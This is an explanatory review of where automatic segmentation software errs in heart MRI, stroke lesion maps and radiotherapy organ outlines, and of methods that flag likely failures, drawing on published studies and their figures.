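In a Dutch study, *Balancing Speed and Accuracy in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Function Post-Processing*, Snel, Poort and colleagues (2021) ran three commercial packages on heart MRI scans from 40 healthy volunteers, then corrected only the basal outlines under a written protocol. Values from an older version of cvi42 accounted for 62% of the variation in right ventricular end-diastolic volume before the correction and 97% after it.

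The bias remained after the basal corrections. End-diastolic volumes were still typically 7% too small in the left ventricle and 8% too small in the right, and left ventricular mass was 21% too high. Snel and colleagues found that the software had drawn the inner border too close to the blood in every slice. In the other two packages, poor outlines outside the base left substantial errors even after the base was corrected.

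They then applied a fixed percentage correction to each cvi42 measurement. With both corrections, 98% of left ventricular end-diastolic volumes came within 6% of the manual value, but only 70% of the masses did. The researchers calculated the correction percentages from the same 40 people they tested them on, so the corrections would probably be somewhat less accurate for new patients. A hospital could still use this method by measuring its own software's bias on a set of local scans.

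*Performance of artificial intelligence for biventricular cardiovascular magnetic resonance volumetric analysis*, a third test, reports that another version of cvi42 also overestimated mass, and that it underestimated left ventricular volumes. The excess mass averaged 26 g before any correction in the Dutch volunteers and 9.4 g in the 2026 comparison. The studies used different software versions, scanners and reference outlines, so it is unclear how much of that drop came from better software.

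#### Papillary muscles

For the main results, Hadler and colleagues counted the papillary muscles as blood for every program and for the expert. They then repeated the calculations with these muscles counted as heart muscle. Medis has a semi-automatic tool for outlining the papillary muscles, but the researchers could not export its results in bulk, so they still counted these muscles as blood for Medis.

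In thickened hearts, Medis then overestimated the end-diastolic volume by 9.8 ml and the end-systolic volume by 12 ml, and underestimated the ejection fraction by 5.7 points. The ejection fraction was too low because a thickened ventricle holds little blood at end-systole, so 12 ml is a much larger percentage error there than 9.8 ml is at end-diastole. In dilated hearts, the same change raised the average end-systolic error from 0.7 to 11.4 ml.

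The outlines could be clean in all these cases. The mismatch would not be visible at the base or apex, so a reviewer would need to know which convention the software follows.

#### Enlarged and thickened hearts

Some errors stood out only when the researchers separated patients by disease. In dilated hearts, cvi42's errors in end-systolic volume had a standard deviation of 13.8 ml, compared with 7.9 ml in the whole group. The Siemens program underestimated the end-diastolic volume of thickened hearts by 12.5 ml, compared with 7.8 ml overall. Each disease group had only about 30 patients, and the researchers did not adjust for the many comparisons, so the individual figures are uncertain. Still, these patients' volumes and mass are likely to affect their treatment.

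#### Whole-case failures

Hadler and colleagues excluded four of their 350 scans because segmentation had failed on many slices and produced nonsensical measurements. One patient had a large blood clot inside the ventricle, and another had thickened muscle with very large papillary muscles. In the other two, the software skipped middle slices that were otherwise good.

Four in 350 is about 1%. The main text does not name the programs that failed, and the averages above exclude these patients. A reviewer who opened only the end slices could miss a gap in the middle of the stack, even though the missing volume would be far larger than one basal slice.

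### An algorithm that predicts the base and apex

In *Assessing the robustness of an artificial intelligence segmentation model* (2026, published online in December 2025), Saad, Ammann and Schulz-Menger tested Nick, a research algorithm supplied by Siemens Healthineers that directly addresses the choice of slices. They tested it on 359 cases, 350 of which included a short-axis stack.

Nick works in four steps:

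1. A U-Net outlines the ventricles on each short-axis slice separately.
2. A second network takes in the whole end-diastolic stack as a three-dimensional block and predicts the basal and apical slices of each ventricle.
3. A third network outlines the chambers on long-axis images. From these outlines the software measures how far the valves move between end-diastole and end-systole, and it shifts the predicted base by that distance.
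4. The software deletes every short-axis outline that lies outside the predicted range.

For example, if a valve moves 14 mm and the slices are 7 mm apart, the end-systolic range starts two slices further down than the end-diastolic range.

The final step can remove a spurious outline around the atrium but cannot add a missing one. If the second network places the base one slice too low, the software deletes an outline that may have been correct. The end-systolic base depends on the end-diastolic prediction, so an error at end-diastole can carry over to end-systole. This would probably lead to few extra slices, many missed ones and volumes that are too small at both moments.

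That is the pattern of the Siemens research program in the vendor comparison, and the two are probably the same program. The average errors and their standard deviations are nearly identical for the right ventricle and for muscle mass:

| Measurement | Siemens program, Hadler and colleagues | Nick, Saad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right ventricle, end-diastolic volume (ml) | −4.9 ± 13.8 | −5.1 ± 13.9 |
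| Right ventricle, end-systolic volume (ml) | +1.6 ± 9.8 | +1.6 ± 9.9 |
| Right ventricle, stroke volume (ml) | −6.6 ± 12.2 | −6.8 ± 12.5 |
| Left ventricular mass (g) | −1.6 ± 15.1 | −1.8 ± 15.5 |
| Left ventricle, end-diastolic volume (ml) | −7.8 ± 13.3 | −4.5 ± 13.5 |
| Left ventricle, end-systolic volume (ml) | −6.4 ± 9.1 | −3.3 ± 10.1 |

The left ventricular volumes differ by about 3 ml. Papillary muscles could explain the difference, because Saad and colleagues counted them as muscle. When Hadler and colleagues switched to counting them as muscle in thickened hearts, the Siemens program's errors moved by 2 to 3.5 ml in the same direction.

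The patients also appear to be the same. Saad and colleagues had 350 short-axis stacks, including 103 from healthy people, 32 from patients with thickened hearts and 33 from patients with dilated ones. Hadler and colleagues also started with 350 and kept 103, 30 and 31 in those groups, and their four exclusions would account exactly for the difference. The overlap is an inference, since neither article mentions it or cites the other, but the two should not count as independent confirmations of each other.

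Saad and colleagues report that Nick processed every case without a technical failure. If the cohorts and the algorithm are the same, the four excluded failures came from the commercial products, and leaving those patients out made the products look more reliable.

In the second article, Nick overestimated muscle mass by 4.0 g in healthy people and underestimated it by 4.3 g in patients, so the errors nearly cancelled in the overall average. The researchers conclude that it draws thin muscle too thick and thick muscle too thin. This could hide the abnormality a clinician is trying to measure. Nick also underestimated right ventricular ejection fraction by 5.5 points in thickened hearts and 3.9 points in dilated ones, compared with 2.5 points overall.

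### What counted as needing correction

Saad and colleagues estimate that fewer than two slices per patient needed correction. In the vendor comparison, the estimate was fewer than three, with Medis needing about one more slice corrected than the other programs. In both studies, the researchers counted the outlines that differed from the reference by more than a set amount, and nobody corrected the software's outlines.

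The cut-offs came from 44 cases that two human readers had outlined. The area cut-off is 1.96 standard deviations of the difference between readers. The Dice cut-off is the readers' median score minus the median absolute deviation, which is a typical distance from the median.

| Outline | Largest acceptable area difference | Lowest acceptable Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular blood, end-diastole | 5.6 cm² | 90% |
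| Left ventricular blood, end-systole | 4.0 cm² | 83% |
| Left ventricular muscle, end-diastole | 5.0 cm² | 71% |
| Right ventricular blood, end-diastole | 7.4 cm² | 82% |
| Right ventricular blood, end-systole | 5.5 cm² | 74% |

Saad and colleagues counted an outline only if it failed both tests, and a slice if at least one of its outlines failed both. Hadler and colleagues list the same cut-offs but don't explain how they combined them. Their low counts suggest that they used the same rule, since most apical outlines would have failed on Dice alone.

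The rule catches a missed basal slice of 12 cm², but a missed apical slice of 2 cm² never counts. It can also pass a stack with a large total error. Suppose the software draws the left ventricular blood pool 2 mm too tight on eight slices with a radius of 25 mm. Each outline is 3.0 cm² too small and has a Dice score of 92%, so it passes both tests. The volume is nevertheless too small by

> 8 × 3.0 × 0.7 ≈ 17 ml

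which is beyond the tolerance of 10.8 ml that the same group used for end-diastolic volume in 2025. At 3 mm too tight, the Dice score drops to 87%, but the area difference of 4.4 cm² still passes. The volume is then 25 ml too small and no slice needs correction under the rule. The excess muscle from cvi42, at 1.0 cm² per middle slice, is also far below the cut-off.

So the counts are useful for estimating how many conspicuous mistakes a reviewer might find, but they do not show that fixing two or three slices would make the measurements right.

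### How far the results apply

Every scan in both studies came from a Siemens scanner. Results could differ on other manufacturers' images, and the Siemens program may have had an advantage. Three Siemens employees co-authored both articles. Hadler and colleagues state that these employees helped design the study but took no part in analysing or interpreting the data. Siemens also supports the research group.

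Saad and colleagues state that none of their cases was used to train or validate Nick. Hadler and colleagues do not describe the training data of the commercial products, so a reader cannot judge how much the test scans differed from it. *Fully automated quantification of biventricular volumes and function in cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, an earlier test of a commercial product on 300 clinical examinations, notes that the vendor had not disclosed the details of its algorithm. Vendors also retrain their programs, so the direction of basal errors could change with an update.

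The Berlin cases may be easier than an ordinary hospital's, because Saad and colleagues excluded images with artefacts and had no patients with congenital heart disease. In the test on 300 examinations, the automatic outlines that a person had to redraw came from poor images or unusual anatomy, such as a surgically repaired congenital defect.

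## Where errors and corrections fall in other organs

The ends of the ventricles are hard to outline partly because of the heart's anatomy. Other organs have their own areas that are hard to outline, and two kinds of study show where they are. Some compare the software's outlines with an expert's, as the heart studies did. Others come from radiotherapy departments, where staff correct automatic outlines in their daily work, so researchers can compare the outlines before and after.

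### The left atrium

The left atrium receives blood from the lungs through the pulmonary veins and passes it through the mitral valve into the left ventricle. *A Global Benchmark of Algorithms for Segmenting Late Gadolinium-Enhanced Cardiac Magnetic Resonance* (Xiong, Xia and colleagues, 2020) reports on a 2018 competition to segment the left atrium on contrast-enhanced MRI. Teams trained their software on 100 scans, and the organisers tested it on another 54. The winning network had an average Dice score of 93.2%.

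Its worst slices were at the two ends of the atrium, next to the mitral valve at the bottom and the pulmonary veins at the top. At the valve, no clear landmark separates the atrium from the ventricle. Experts close the outline there with a flat plane, and Xiong and colleagues suspect that they differ on where to put it. The same border also causes problems at the base of the left ventricle, which lies on its other side. The veins at the top are often very small, and their shape varies greatly between patients.

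The slices in these scans are only 0.625 mm apart, so one wrong slice hardly changes the volume. What matters is how far the software misplaces the whole plane. If the opening measures 10 cm² and the plane is 5 mm too low, the measured volume rises by

> 10 × 0.5 = 5 ml

spread over eight slices. A reviewer could probably judge the position of the plane more quickly on a lengthwise view than by going through those slices one at a time.

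There is much less evidence by position than for the ventricles. Xiong and colleagues plot the slice-by-slice scores of a single scan, which had an overall Dice score of 92.6%, and give no averages by position for the rest. The small size of the veins alone would also lower their Dice scores. The 154 scans came from only 60 patients, so unless the organisers kept each patient's scans in the same set, some of the test patients were also in the training set.

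### Stroke lesions on a standard brain

A stroke can damage almost any part of the brain. To see where software makes errors in segmenting this damage, Roca, Daouairi and colleagues (2026), in *ISLA*, mapped the errors onto a standard brain. They tested six programs on diffusion-weighted MRI, which shows fresh stroke damage as a bright area. The 590 test patients all had a blocked large artery, and their scans came from 20 French hospital centres. Radiologists drew the reference segmentations.

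The researchers built the error maps in five steps:

1. They compared each program's outline with the radiologist's, voxel by voxel. The false-positive map marks the voxels that only the program labelled as damaged, and the false-negative map marks those that only the radiologist labelled.
2. They removed the skull from the image and warped the patient's brain to fit a template, a standard brain image with 1 mm voxels. The warp can stretch one region while it shrinks another.
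3. They applied the same warp to the two error maps, so that a given point lay in roughly the same part of the brain in every patient.
4. They averaged the maps over all patients. A value of 3% in the false-negative map means that the program missed damaged tissue at that point in 3% of patients.
5. They smoothed the averages slightly and hid values below 0.5%, which corresponds to about three of the 590 patients.

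They also mapped distant errors separately. A distant false positive lies more than 5 mm from anything the radiologist outlined, and a distant false negative lies more than 5 mm from anything the program outlined. These maps leave out slightly misplaced borders, so they mostly show lesions that the program marked falsely or missed.

Three of the programs, DeepISLES, PAT and DAGMNet, came already trained from other groups. The researchers trained the other three: nnU-Net, their own program ISLA, and ISLA-MT, a variant that also learned from unoutlined scans from the test hospitals. The table lists the main places where the programs' errors differed.

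| Place | Error | Programs most affected | Usual cause in the example cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips of the temporal lobes | False positives | DAGMNet | Artefacts where tissue meets air |
| In front of the temporal lobes, outside the brain | False positives | DAGMNet | Distortion from an uneven magnetic field |
| Upper rear of the brain | False positives | PAT, DAGMNet, nnU-Net | Gradual changes in brightness across the image |
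| Deep Sylvian region, at the side of the brain | False negatives | PAT, DAGMNet | Faint, patchy lesions |
| Upper left of the brain | False negatives | PAT, DAGMNet, nnU-Net | Faint, patchy lesions |
| Most of the brain | False negatives | DeepISLES | A general tendency to outline too little |

The errors tended to occur at artefacts and faint lesions, and their location depended on the program. nnU-Net and ISLA were trained on the same scans, but only nnU-Net produced many false positives in the upper rear of the brain. ISLA evens out gradual changes in brightness before detecting lesions, which probably explains the difference. A hospital would therefore need an error map specific to the program it uses.

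Disagreement between radiologists explains only part of the errors. Two radiologists independently outlined 28 of the cases, and they agreed with each other significantly better than any program agreed with the reference.

The false-negative maps are easy to misread because they show the share of all patients with a missed lesion at each point, not the share of lesions missed there. Suppose 20% of patients have damage at one point and the program misses it in a tenth of them, so the map shows 2%. At another point, only 2% of patients have damage and the program misses it in half of them, so the map shows 1%. The first point looks worse, although a lesion at the second is five times as likely to be missed. Dividing each value by the share of patients with a lesion at that point would give the miss rate. Most lesions in this group were in the areas that the brain's front and middle arteries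 supply. DeepISLES missed relatively little in the cerebellum and at the back of the brain, but that may only be because few of these patients had damage there.

The maps also can't show whether errors gather in the top and bottom slices of each lesion. One patient's lesion may end at the height where another's is widest, so averaging on a template mixes end slices with middle ones. To test for this, researchers would have to group slices by their position within the lesion, as the heart studies did for the ventricle.

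### Turning a year of corrections into a map

Before radiotherapy, staff outline the healthy organs near the tumour on a CT scan so the treatment plan can limit the dose to them. When software draws these outlines, staff usually still change something. In *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, the first reviewer judged that 15.9% of 396 automatic sets of outlines needed no edits, 64.4% needed minor ones and the rest needed moderate or major ones. Such totals don't show where in each organ the edits were.

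Brouwer, Boukerroui and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of manual adjustment performed in clinical practice following deep learning contouring*, located the corrections that technologists made when they checked a commercial network's organ outlines for treatment. The outlines came from 103 patients with head and neck cancer at a hospital in Groningen. Several of the researchers worked for Mirada Medical, the software's vendor.

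The researchers turned each corrected outline into a three-dimensional surface covered with closely spaced points. From every point, they measured the shortest distance to the surface of the automatic outline. A positive distance means the technologist moved the border outwards, and zero means it did not move.

To combine data from different patients, the researchers used the corrected outline with the median volume as the reference shape for each organ, because an average of many shapes may not look like a real organ. They then fitted each patient's surface to the reference, first by moving and turning it as a whole and then by deforming it locally. The fitting gave less weight to pairs of points where the two surfaces faced different ways, which reduced the risk of assigning an edit to the wrong side of an organ. They used four reference shapes for the mouth, partly because an open mouth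 can't be fitted sensibly to a closed one.

The researchers calculated the median edit and the 10th-to-90th percentile range at each point on the reference shape. The invented examples below show how to read the two together.

| Edits at one point in 100 patients | Median | 10th to 90th percentile | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm in all 100 | 0 mm | 0 to 0 mm | Staff accept the border |
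| 4 mm in 20, 5 mm in 60, 6 mm in 20 | 5 mm | 4 to 6 mm | Systematic fault |
| 0 mm in 80, 15 mm in 20 | 0 mm | 0 to 15 mm | Occasional failure, or staff who disagree |
| 0 mm in 95, 15 mm in 5 | 0 mm | 0 to 0 mm | Rare failure that the map does not show |

A high median with a narrow range means that nearly every patient needed the same correction. The vendor can fix such a fault once, by retraining the network or changing a setting. A low median with a wide range means that the border was usually acceptable but technologists sometimes moved it a long way. The map alone can't show whether the software failed in those patients or the technologists disagreed about where the border belongs. To find out, Brouwer and colleagues suggest having several people correct the same patients' segmentations.

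The last row shows that a fault affecting fewer than one patient in ten can be absent from a percentile map, however large the fault is. The brainstem may be an example. Technologists hardly changed it overall, but they moved about 1% of its surface points by 10 mm. The researchers could see this only because they also plotted all the distances together.

Because these maps measure distance only from the corrected surface to the automatic one, they show long additions clearly but barely show long deletions. Suppose the spinal cord is a tube with a radius of 5 mm. If the technologist adds 80 mm to the end of it, the new end is 80 mm from the automatic surface. If the technologist removes 80 mm, no point on the corrected surface is more than 5 mm from the automatic one, because the wall of the original tube still surrounds the new end.

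### What the head and neck corrections showed

The median edit was under 2 mm for every organ, less than the thickness of one CT slice. The medians were all positive, so the technologists mostly enlarged the outlines. Brouwer and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many people's outlines averages and smooths them, which makes its own outlines slightly too small.

Larger edits were concentrated in a few places. The median exceeded 2 mm in seven regions, and five of them were at the top or bottom of a structure:

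- the top of the arytenoids, two small cartilages in the larynx
- the top of the glottic area, around the vocal cords
- the bottom of the supraglottic larynx, the part above the vocal cords
- the bottom of the cricopharyngeal inlet, where the throat meets the oesophagus
- the bottom of the spinal cord

The other two were at the front of the cheek lining and the front of the throat wall muscles. The distances tended to cluster at multiples of 2 mm, the slice thickness, as they would if technologists often lengthened or shortened a structure by whole slices. So in the head and neck, too, many corrections changed where a structure starts or stops.

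The spinal cord had the largest edits. More than a third of its surface points moved by 10 mm or more, nearly all at the lower end. This doesn't mean that a third of the automatic outline was wrong. If the software draws 130 mm of cord and the technologist adds another 80 mm below it, the corrected cord is 210 mm long. The points at least 10 mm beyond the old end then make up

> (80 − 10) ÷ 210 ≈ 33%

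of its length, even if the technologist left the original 130 mm untouched. Brouwer and colleagues found that the rest of the cord did in fact need no editing.

Some regions had errors only in certain patients. The upper part of the carotid arteries, which run through the neck to the head, needed corrections of up to several centimetres. The largest edits were in patients with large tumours nearby or severe artefacts from dental work. The mouth needed little correction when it was closed, but outlines of a wide-open mouth had a median edit of 2.1 mm overall and 2.9 mm at the bottom.

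### Software faults and differences over the rules

A correction means the technologist disagreed with the software, but either may have departed from the guideline. Brouwer and colleagues examined the main patterns of correction and found examples of both.

The clearest software fault was in the lower jaw, where the map showed consistent edits at the coronoid process, a projection at the top of the jawbone. On a horizontal slice, this projection can appear as a small region separate from the rest of the bone. The software had apparently been deleting such regions, and the vendor corrected the fault after the study revealed it. The clean-up step in the Berlin heart study could make the same error with any organ that appears as more than one region in a slice.

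Differences at the lower end of the spinal cord were mostly about where the rules say the outline should stop. The guideline ends the cord at the third thoracic vertebra but extends it further when the treated area reaches low in the body. Most of the outlines used for training stopped at that vertebra, so the network's did too. Technologists often outlined the cord to the end of the scan, which was further than the guideline required. The network could not always have stopped in the right place, because the correct end depends on the treatment area, which can't be determined from the anatomy alone. Brouwer and colleagues suggest having the software outline the whole cord, because deleting the excess is easier than adding a missing part.

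The technologists also made the edits at the front of the throat muscles and cheeks. They extended the muscle outlines further forward than the guideline describes, and in some patients they included the lips in the lining of the cheeks. Retraining the network on these edited outlines would teach it the same mistakes.

The parotid glands, the salivary glands in front of the ears, showed both kinds of pattern. The technologists consistently extended the outline upwards at the top of the gland, which suggests that the network needs more training there. Their edits at the front varied from patient to patient. The gland follows its duct forwards by a different amount in each person, and experts are known to disagree about where it ends.

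A distribution shift may have added to the editing, because the hospital had changed its head supports since it collected the training scans and patients now lay with their necks tilted further back. *Real-world analysis of manual editing of deep learning contouring in the thorax* (Vaassen, Boukerroui and colleagues, 2022) is a similar study of more than 700 breast and lung patients. The regions that staff adjusted also differed between organs in that study. In a later audit in London, a change of CT protocol affected how much correction the outlines needed.

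### Where long organs start and stop

That audit is *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025). The audit used a different vendor's software, and a script compared the automatic outlines of 1,255 patients with the versions that clinicians approved. The script gave each organ a surface Dice score, the share of the two surfaces that lie within 3 mm of each other, but did not map the edits. The researchers investigated the organs and patients that stood out.

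Two of the faults were at the end of an organ. When the software outlined the heart together with the upper part of the pulmonary artery, it stopped too low. The vendor fixed this with an update about six months after the hospital began using the software. The software also sometimes outlined only the lower section of the oesophagus. This happened in 5 of 11 patients during one two-month period, and the hospital reported it to the vendor.

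In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026) also saw outlines of the oesophagus that stopped abruptly, this time drawn by a third vendor's product. Some of the researchers hold stock in the company. The missing section had little effect on the Dice score but greatly increased the Hausdorff distance. Reviewers still rated these outlines as acceptable because adding a few slices is quick. They rejected outlines with badly irregular borders, which would have needed redrawing slice by slice. Missing ends can therefore be the most conspicuous errors on a map and also among the easiest to correct.

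Before scoring long organs, the researchers cut off any part of the software's outline that ran past the end of the expert's, but they still counted it as an error when the software stopped short. That is reasonable when the expert outlined only the section relevant to treatment, though it means the scores can't measure how often the software went too far.

At least two of four reviewers judged 49 outlines unusable. The researchers attributed 35 of these complete failures to the patient's anatomy and 10 to image artefacts, so position along the organ explained few of them. Outlines of the aorta failed in 10% of typical patients and 60% of atypical patients, who had a collapsed lung or a pacemaker. A clinician who sees a collapsed lung on the scan therefore has reason to check the whole aorta, not only its ends.

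Endo, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system*, tested a fourth product on 120 patients, 20 for each of six body regions. Radiation oncologists scored each automatic outline by how much correction they thought it would need, so the scores are judgements rather than records of edits in routine care. They considered 76% of the outlines usable with corrections to at most three slices.

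The brainstem often needed such a correction. The software's outline missed a little of it at the top and overlapped the spinal cord's outline at the bottom. The brainstem continues into the cord without a gap, so a rule has to set the border, much as it does between the atrium and the ventricle. With CT slices 1 or 2 mm thick, a correction of three slices spans at most 6 mm, which is less than the thickness of a single slice in most short-axis stacks of the heart.

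Endo and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to different definitions of where each structure begins and ends. They had deliberately left their hospital's limits out of the software's settings to test it unadjusted. The heart always needed corrections on four or more slices, partly because the software and the hospital set its upper and lower limits differently. The software outlined the full length of the spinal cord, while clinicians had outlined only the part they needed, so the Hausdorff distance exceeded 150 mm in many cases. A hospital could prevent many of these differences by entering its own limits before using the software.

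In the abdomen, Endo and colleagues again found discrepancies at the upper and lower margins, but the automatic outlines also frequently overlapped neighbouring organs. A reviewer who checked only the ends would miss an overlap halfway along the stomach or duodenum. The automatic outlines were larger than the manual ones in 72% of structures, whereas the Groningen technologists had mostly enlarged the automatic outlines they corrected. A hospital therefore can't safely assume that a product it hasn't tested will draw outlines too large or too small.

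### Errors that leave no correction

Records of edits contain only what reviewers noticed and chose to change. Suppose the software misplaces the upper end of an organ in 30 of 100 patients and the lower end in 15. If reviewers notice and correct half of the upper-end errors and all of the lower-end errors, the records will show 15 corrections at each end, although the upper end was wrong twice as often. Fifteen patients will still have a faulty outline.

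Reviewers also leave some errors uncorrected on purpose. Staff told Mason and colleagues that they had stopped adjusting parts of an organ where a change would not affect the treatment plan. An edit map therefore partly reflects where the tumours were. An unedited region far from the tumours may be accurate, or reviewers may not have thought it worth correcting. Simões, van der Velden and colleagues (2026), in *Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use*, point out that departments have no objective criteria for when to edit, so two reviewers may treat the same outline differently.

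The most complete failures can also be missing from a comparison of outlines. Brouwer and colleagues needed both an automatic and a corrected outline to measure a distance. Their comparison therefore excluded structures the software didn't draw, which were mostly the arytenoids. It also excluded structures whose automatic outline a technologist had deleted, for instance because a surgeon had removed the organ or a tumour had grown into it.

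To estimate how many errors reviewers miss, a department could ask an expert to outline the organs on scans from a random sample of patients without seeing the automatic result. Comparing these outlines with the approved versions would reveal errors that nobody corrected, along with some disagreement between experts. The sample would have to be random because staff have already noticed a problem in the outlines they flagged.

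## Software that predicts where an outline is wrong

The average pattern of errors across patients only roughly predicts where the errors are in one patient's scan. If a program chooses the wrong basal slice in one heart in eight, a reviewer who always checks that slice will find nothing to fix there in the other seven. The reviewer may also miss an error in the middle of the heart.

Several research groups have built software that estimates where the outlines on a particular scan are likely to be wrong. A new patient's scan has no reference segmentation to compare against, so the software has to rely on the image and the segmentation network's output. Some methods measure how uncertain the network was. Others train a second network on the mistakes a segmentation network made on earlier scans.

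### Uncertainty maps

A segmentation network gives every pixel a probability for each label, and the most probable label wins. The simplest uncertainty map shows how close each pixel was to a toss-up, usually measured as entropy. With only two labels, and p as the probability that the pixel belongs to the ventricle,

> Entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.47 when p is 0.9, and 0.08 when p is 0.99.

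Other maps come from repeated predictions. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software runs the network several times on the same image and randomly switches off some of its units each time. In test-time augmentation, it runs the network on altered copies of the image, such as flipped or rotated ones. In an ensemble, it runs several separately trained networks on the image. With all three methods, the map shows how much the predictions differ at each pixel.

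In *Lost in Tracking*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran ten versions of a network, each with different weights, on a slice through the base of the right ventricle. The volumes calculated from the ten outlines ranged from 0.2 to 37.8 ml, a spread that a reviewer shown only one outline would not see.

Much of this uncertainty came from the training data. In the ACDC collection, the experts had labelled the right ventricular outflow tract as ventricle in some cases and as background in others. Zhao and colleagues redrew the outline of the right ventricle on 240 basal slices, with guidance from an expert cardiologist, and retrained the networks. On one example slice, the standard deviation of the ten volumes fell from 12.3 ml to between 1.1 and 1.4 ml. But agreement within an ensemble doesn't prove the outline is right. If the experts had always left out the outflow tract, the networks would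 probably have produced similar volumes that were all too small.

The researchers also used uncertainty during segmentation. They trained another network to track tissue from one frame of the film to a later one. Tracking fails where the valve or the atrium moves through the slice, so a map of the failures shows where the anatomy changes. When the segmentation network received this map along with the image, its Dice score for the basal right ventricle rose from 80.7% to 84.0% at end-systole and from 90.1% to 91.3% at end-diastole.

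A basic weakness of uncertainty maps as a guide for reviewers is that they show a rim of high entropy along every outline, including correct ones. The predicted probability is close to 1 well inside a structure and close to 0 well outside it, so it passes through 0.5 in between. The outline follows the 0.5 line, where entropy is highest.

A region that the network has confidently missed may have no such rim. Suppose the network misses the ventricle on a basal slice and gives every pixel a 2% probability of belonging to it. The entropy is only 0.14 across the whole slice, so the map is dark and doesn't warn the reviewer about the missed ventricle. Repeated predictions don't help if they all contain the same mistake, as those of the three Berlin networks did on difficult slices.

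### Finding local failures in heart scans

In *Automatic segmentation with detection of local segmentation failures in cardiac MRI*, Sander, de Vos and Išgum (2020) tried to turn uncertainty maps into usable warnings. They used short-axis stacks from 100 ACDC patients, repeatedly training on 75 patients and testing on the other 25 until every patient had been in a test group.

They first had to decide which errors deserved a warning, because a reviewer has no reason to fix differences that two experts might also have. They counted a wrongly labelled voxel as part of a failure if it met these conditions:

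- It lay more than two voxels from the reference border if it was inside the structure, or more than three if it was outside. These distances averaged 3.1 and 4.65 mm. The inner limit was stricter because networks tend to draw heart structures too small.
- It belonged to a connected cluster of at least ten such voxels. This minimum did not apply to apical slices, where the structures are small.

Any error on a slice above the base or below the apex counted as a failure, whatever its size or distance.

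Flagging every uncertain voxel would have marked long stretches of correct border, so Sander and colleagues trained a network to detect failures from the image and its uncertainty map. The network divided each slice into squares of 8 by 8 voxels, about 11 mm across, and estimated the probability that each square contained a failure. Only 1.5 to 3% of the squares contained one, so the researchers gave those squares extra weight in training.

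The researchers tested three segmentation networks, each trained with two loss functions, and two kinds of uncertainty map. Average precision for detecting faulty slices ranged from 67% to 87%. This measure summarises what share of flagged slices are truly faulty as the software flags more of them. It depends on how common faulty slices are, because flagging slices at random would score roughly the share that contain a failure. That share was 58% for the segmentation network with the 87% result and 35% for the one with the 67% result, so the detector was about 30 percentage points better than chance in both cases.

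Sander and colleagues then measured how much correcting the flagged squares could improve the outlines. In a simulation on all 100 patients, they replaced the labels in every flagged square with the reference labels. This gives an upper limit because it assumes that the reviewer always agrees with the reference expert. For 50 randomly chosen patients, an expert corrected the outlines but was allowed to change them only inside the flagged squares. The table compares the results for those 50 patients.

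| Measure | Automatic outline | Expert corrects flagged squares | Reference labels in flagged squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle, Dice at end-systole | 0.916 | 0.927 | 0.939 |
| Right ventricle, Dice at end-systole | 0.854 | 0.868 | 0.915 |
| Right ventricle, Hausdorff distance at end-diastole (mm) | 15.7 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Left ventricular ejection fraction, average absolute error (points) | 5.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
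| Right ventricular ejection fraction, average absolute error (points) | 8.0 | 7.7 | 4.5 |

The expert removed most of the worst border errors in the right ventricle but barely improved the estimate of its ejection fraction. The warnings were the same in both columns, so the gap comes from what the expert did inside the flagged squares. Sander and colleagues attribute the gap to the usual disagreement between experts and to differences in outlining rules between hospitals.

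Correction took less than two minutes per patient, whereas an expert typically needs 20 minutes to outline the same images by hand. That comparison overstates the time saved by the warnings, because most of the saving may come from starting with an automatic outline. A fairer test would be to time another expert reviewing the same outlines without the flagged squares.

The study defined failure so strictly that almost every patient had at least one faulty slice, which the researchers admit could make the method less practical in a clinic. ACDC's image stacks are also truncated, so the study is a limited test of the method at the base of the heart.

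### Confidence on unfamiliar scans

All the scans in that study came from one hospital. In *Self-supervised Out-of-distribution Detection for Cardiac CMR Segmentation*, Gonzalez and Mukhopadhyay (2021) examined what happens to confidence when the scanner changes. In their example, three networks outlined the left ventricular blood pool in the same patient. The network trained on scans from the same manufacturer had a Dice score of 0.96, while networks trained on two other collections scored 0.86 and 0.73. All three had a confidence of 0.99, measured by the probability of the winning label. This is called silent failure because the confidence score does not change when the outline gets worse.

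Averaging confidence over a whole image may hide a local drop. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels. If each is 1.5 mm wide, a blood pool with a radius of 25 mm covers only about 870 of them. If the network's confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.60 throughout the pool and stayed at 0.99 elsewhere, the image's average would fall only to 0.985.

Gonzalez and Mukhopadhyay then tested whether several scores could be used to detect unfamiliar scans. They trained each network on one collection of scans, from Siemens, Philips or General Electric, and treated the other two collections as unfamiliar. They set each score's threshold so that 95% of familiar scans would pass. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar scans that also passed, so lower is better.

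| Score | Trained on Siemens | Trained on Philips | Trained on General Electric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the winning label | 93 | 90 | 91 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85 | 72 | 23 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 86 | 37 | 6 |
| Dropout plus side task | 60 | 58 | 19 |
| Ensemble plus side task | 49 | 17 | 5 |

The plain probability was almost useless. For the side task in the last two rows, which the researchers added themselves, the network also learned during training to recognise an altered copy of an image as the same image and to tell it apart from another patient's. The software can score this task on a new scan without an expert's outline, and an unusually poor score suggests that the scan is unlike the training data. When the researchers used edge detection as the side task instead, the combination with dropout failed to flag 81% of unfamiliar scans for the Philips network,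 compared with 33% for dropout alone.

Even if software could identify unfamiliar scans perfectly, a hospital that reviewed only those scans would miss some bad outlines and spend time on good ones. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) compared failure detection methods on several organs and diseases. Its baseline network had a median Dice score of around 0.9 on familiar scans, but it failed on several of them, especially in the collections of kidney tumours and Covid-19 lung scans. It also segmented some unfamiliar scans well.

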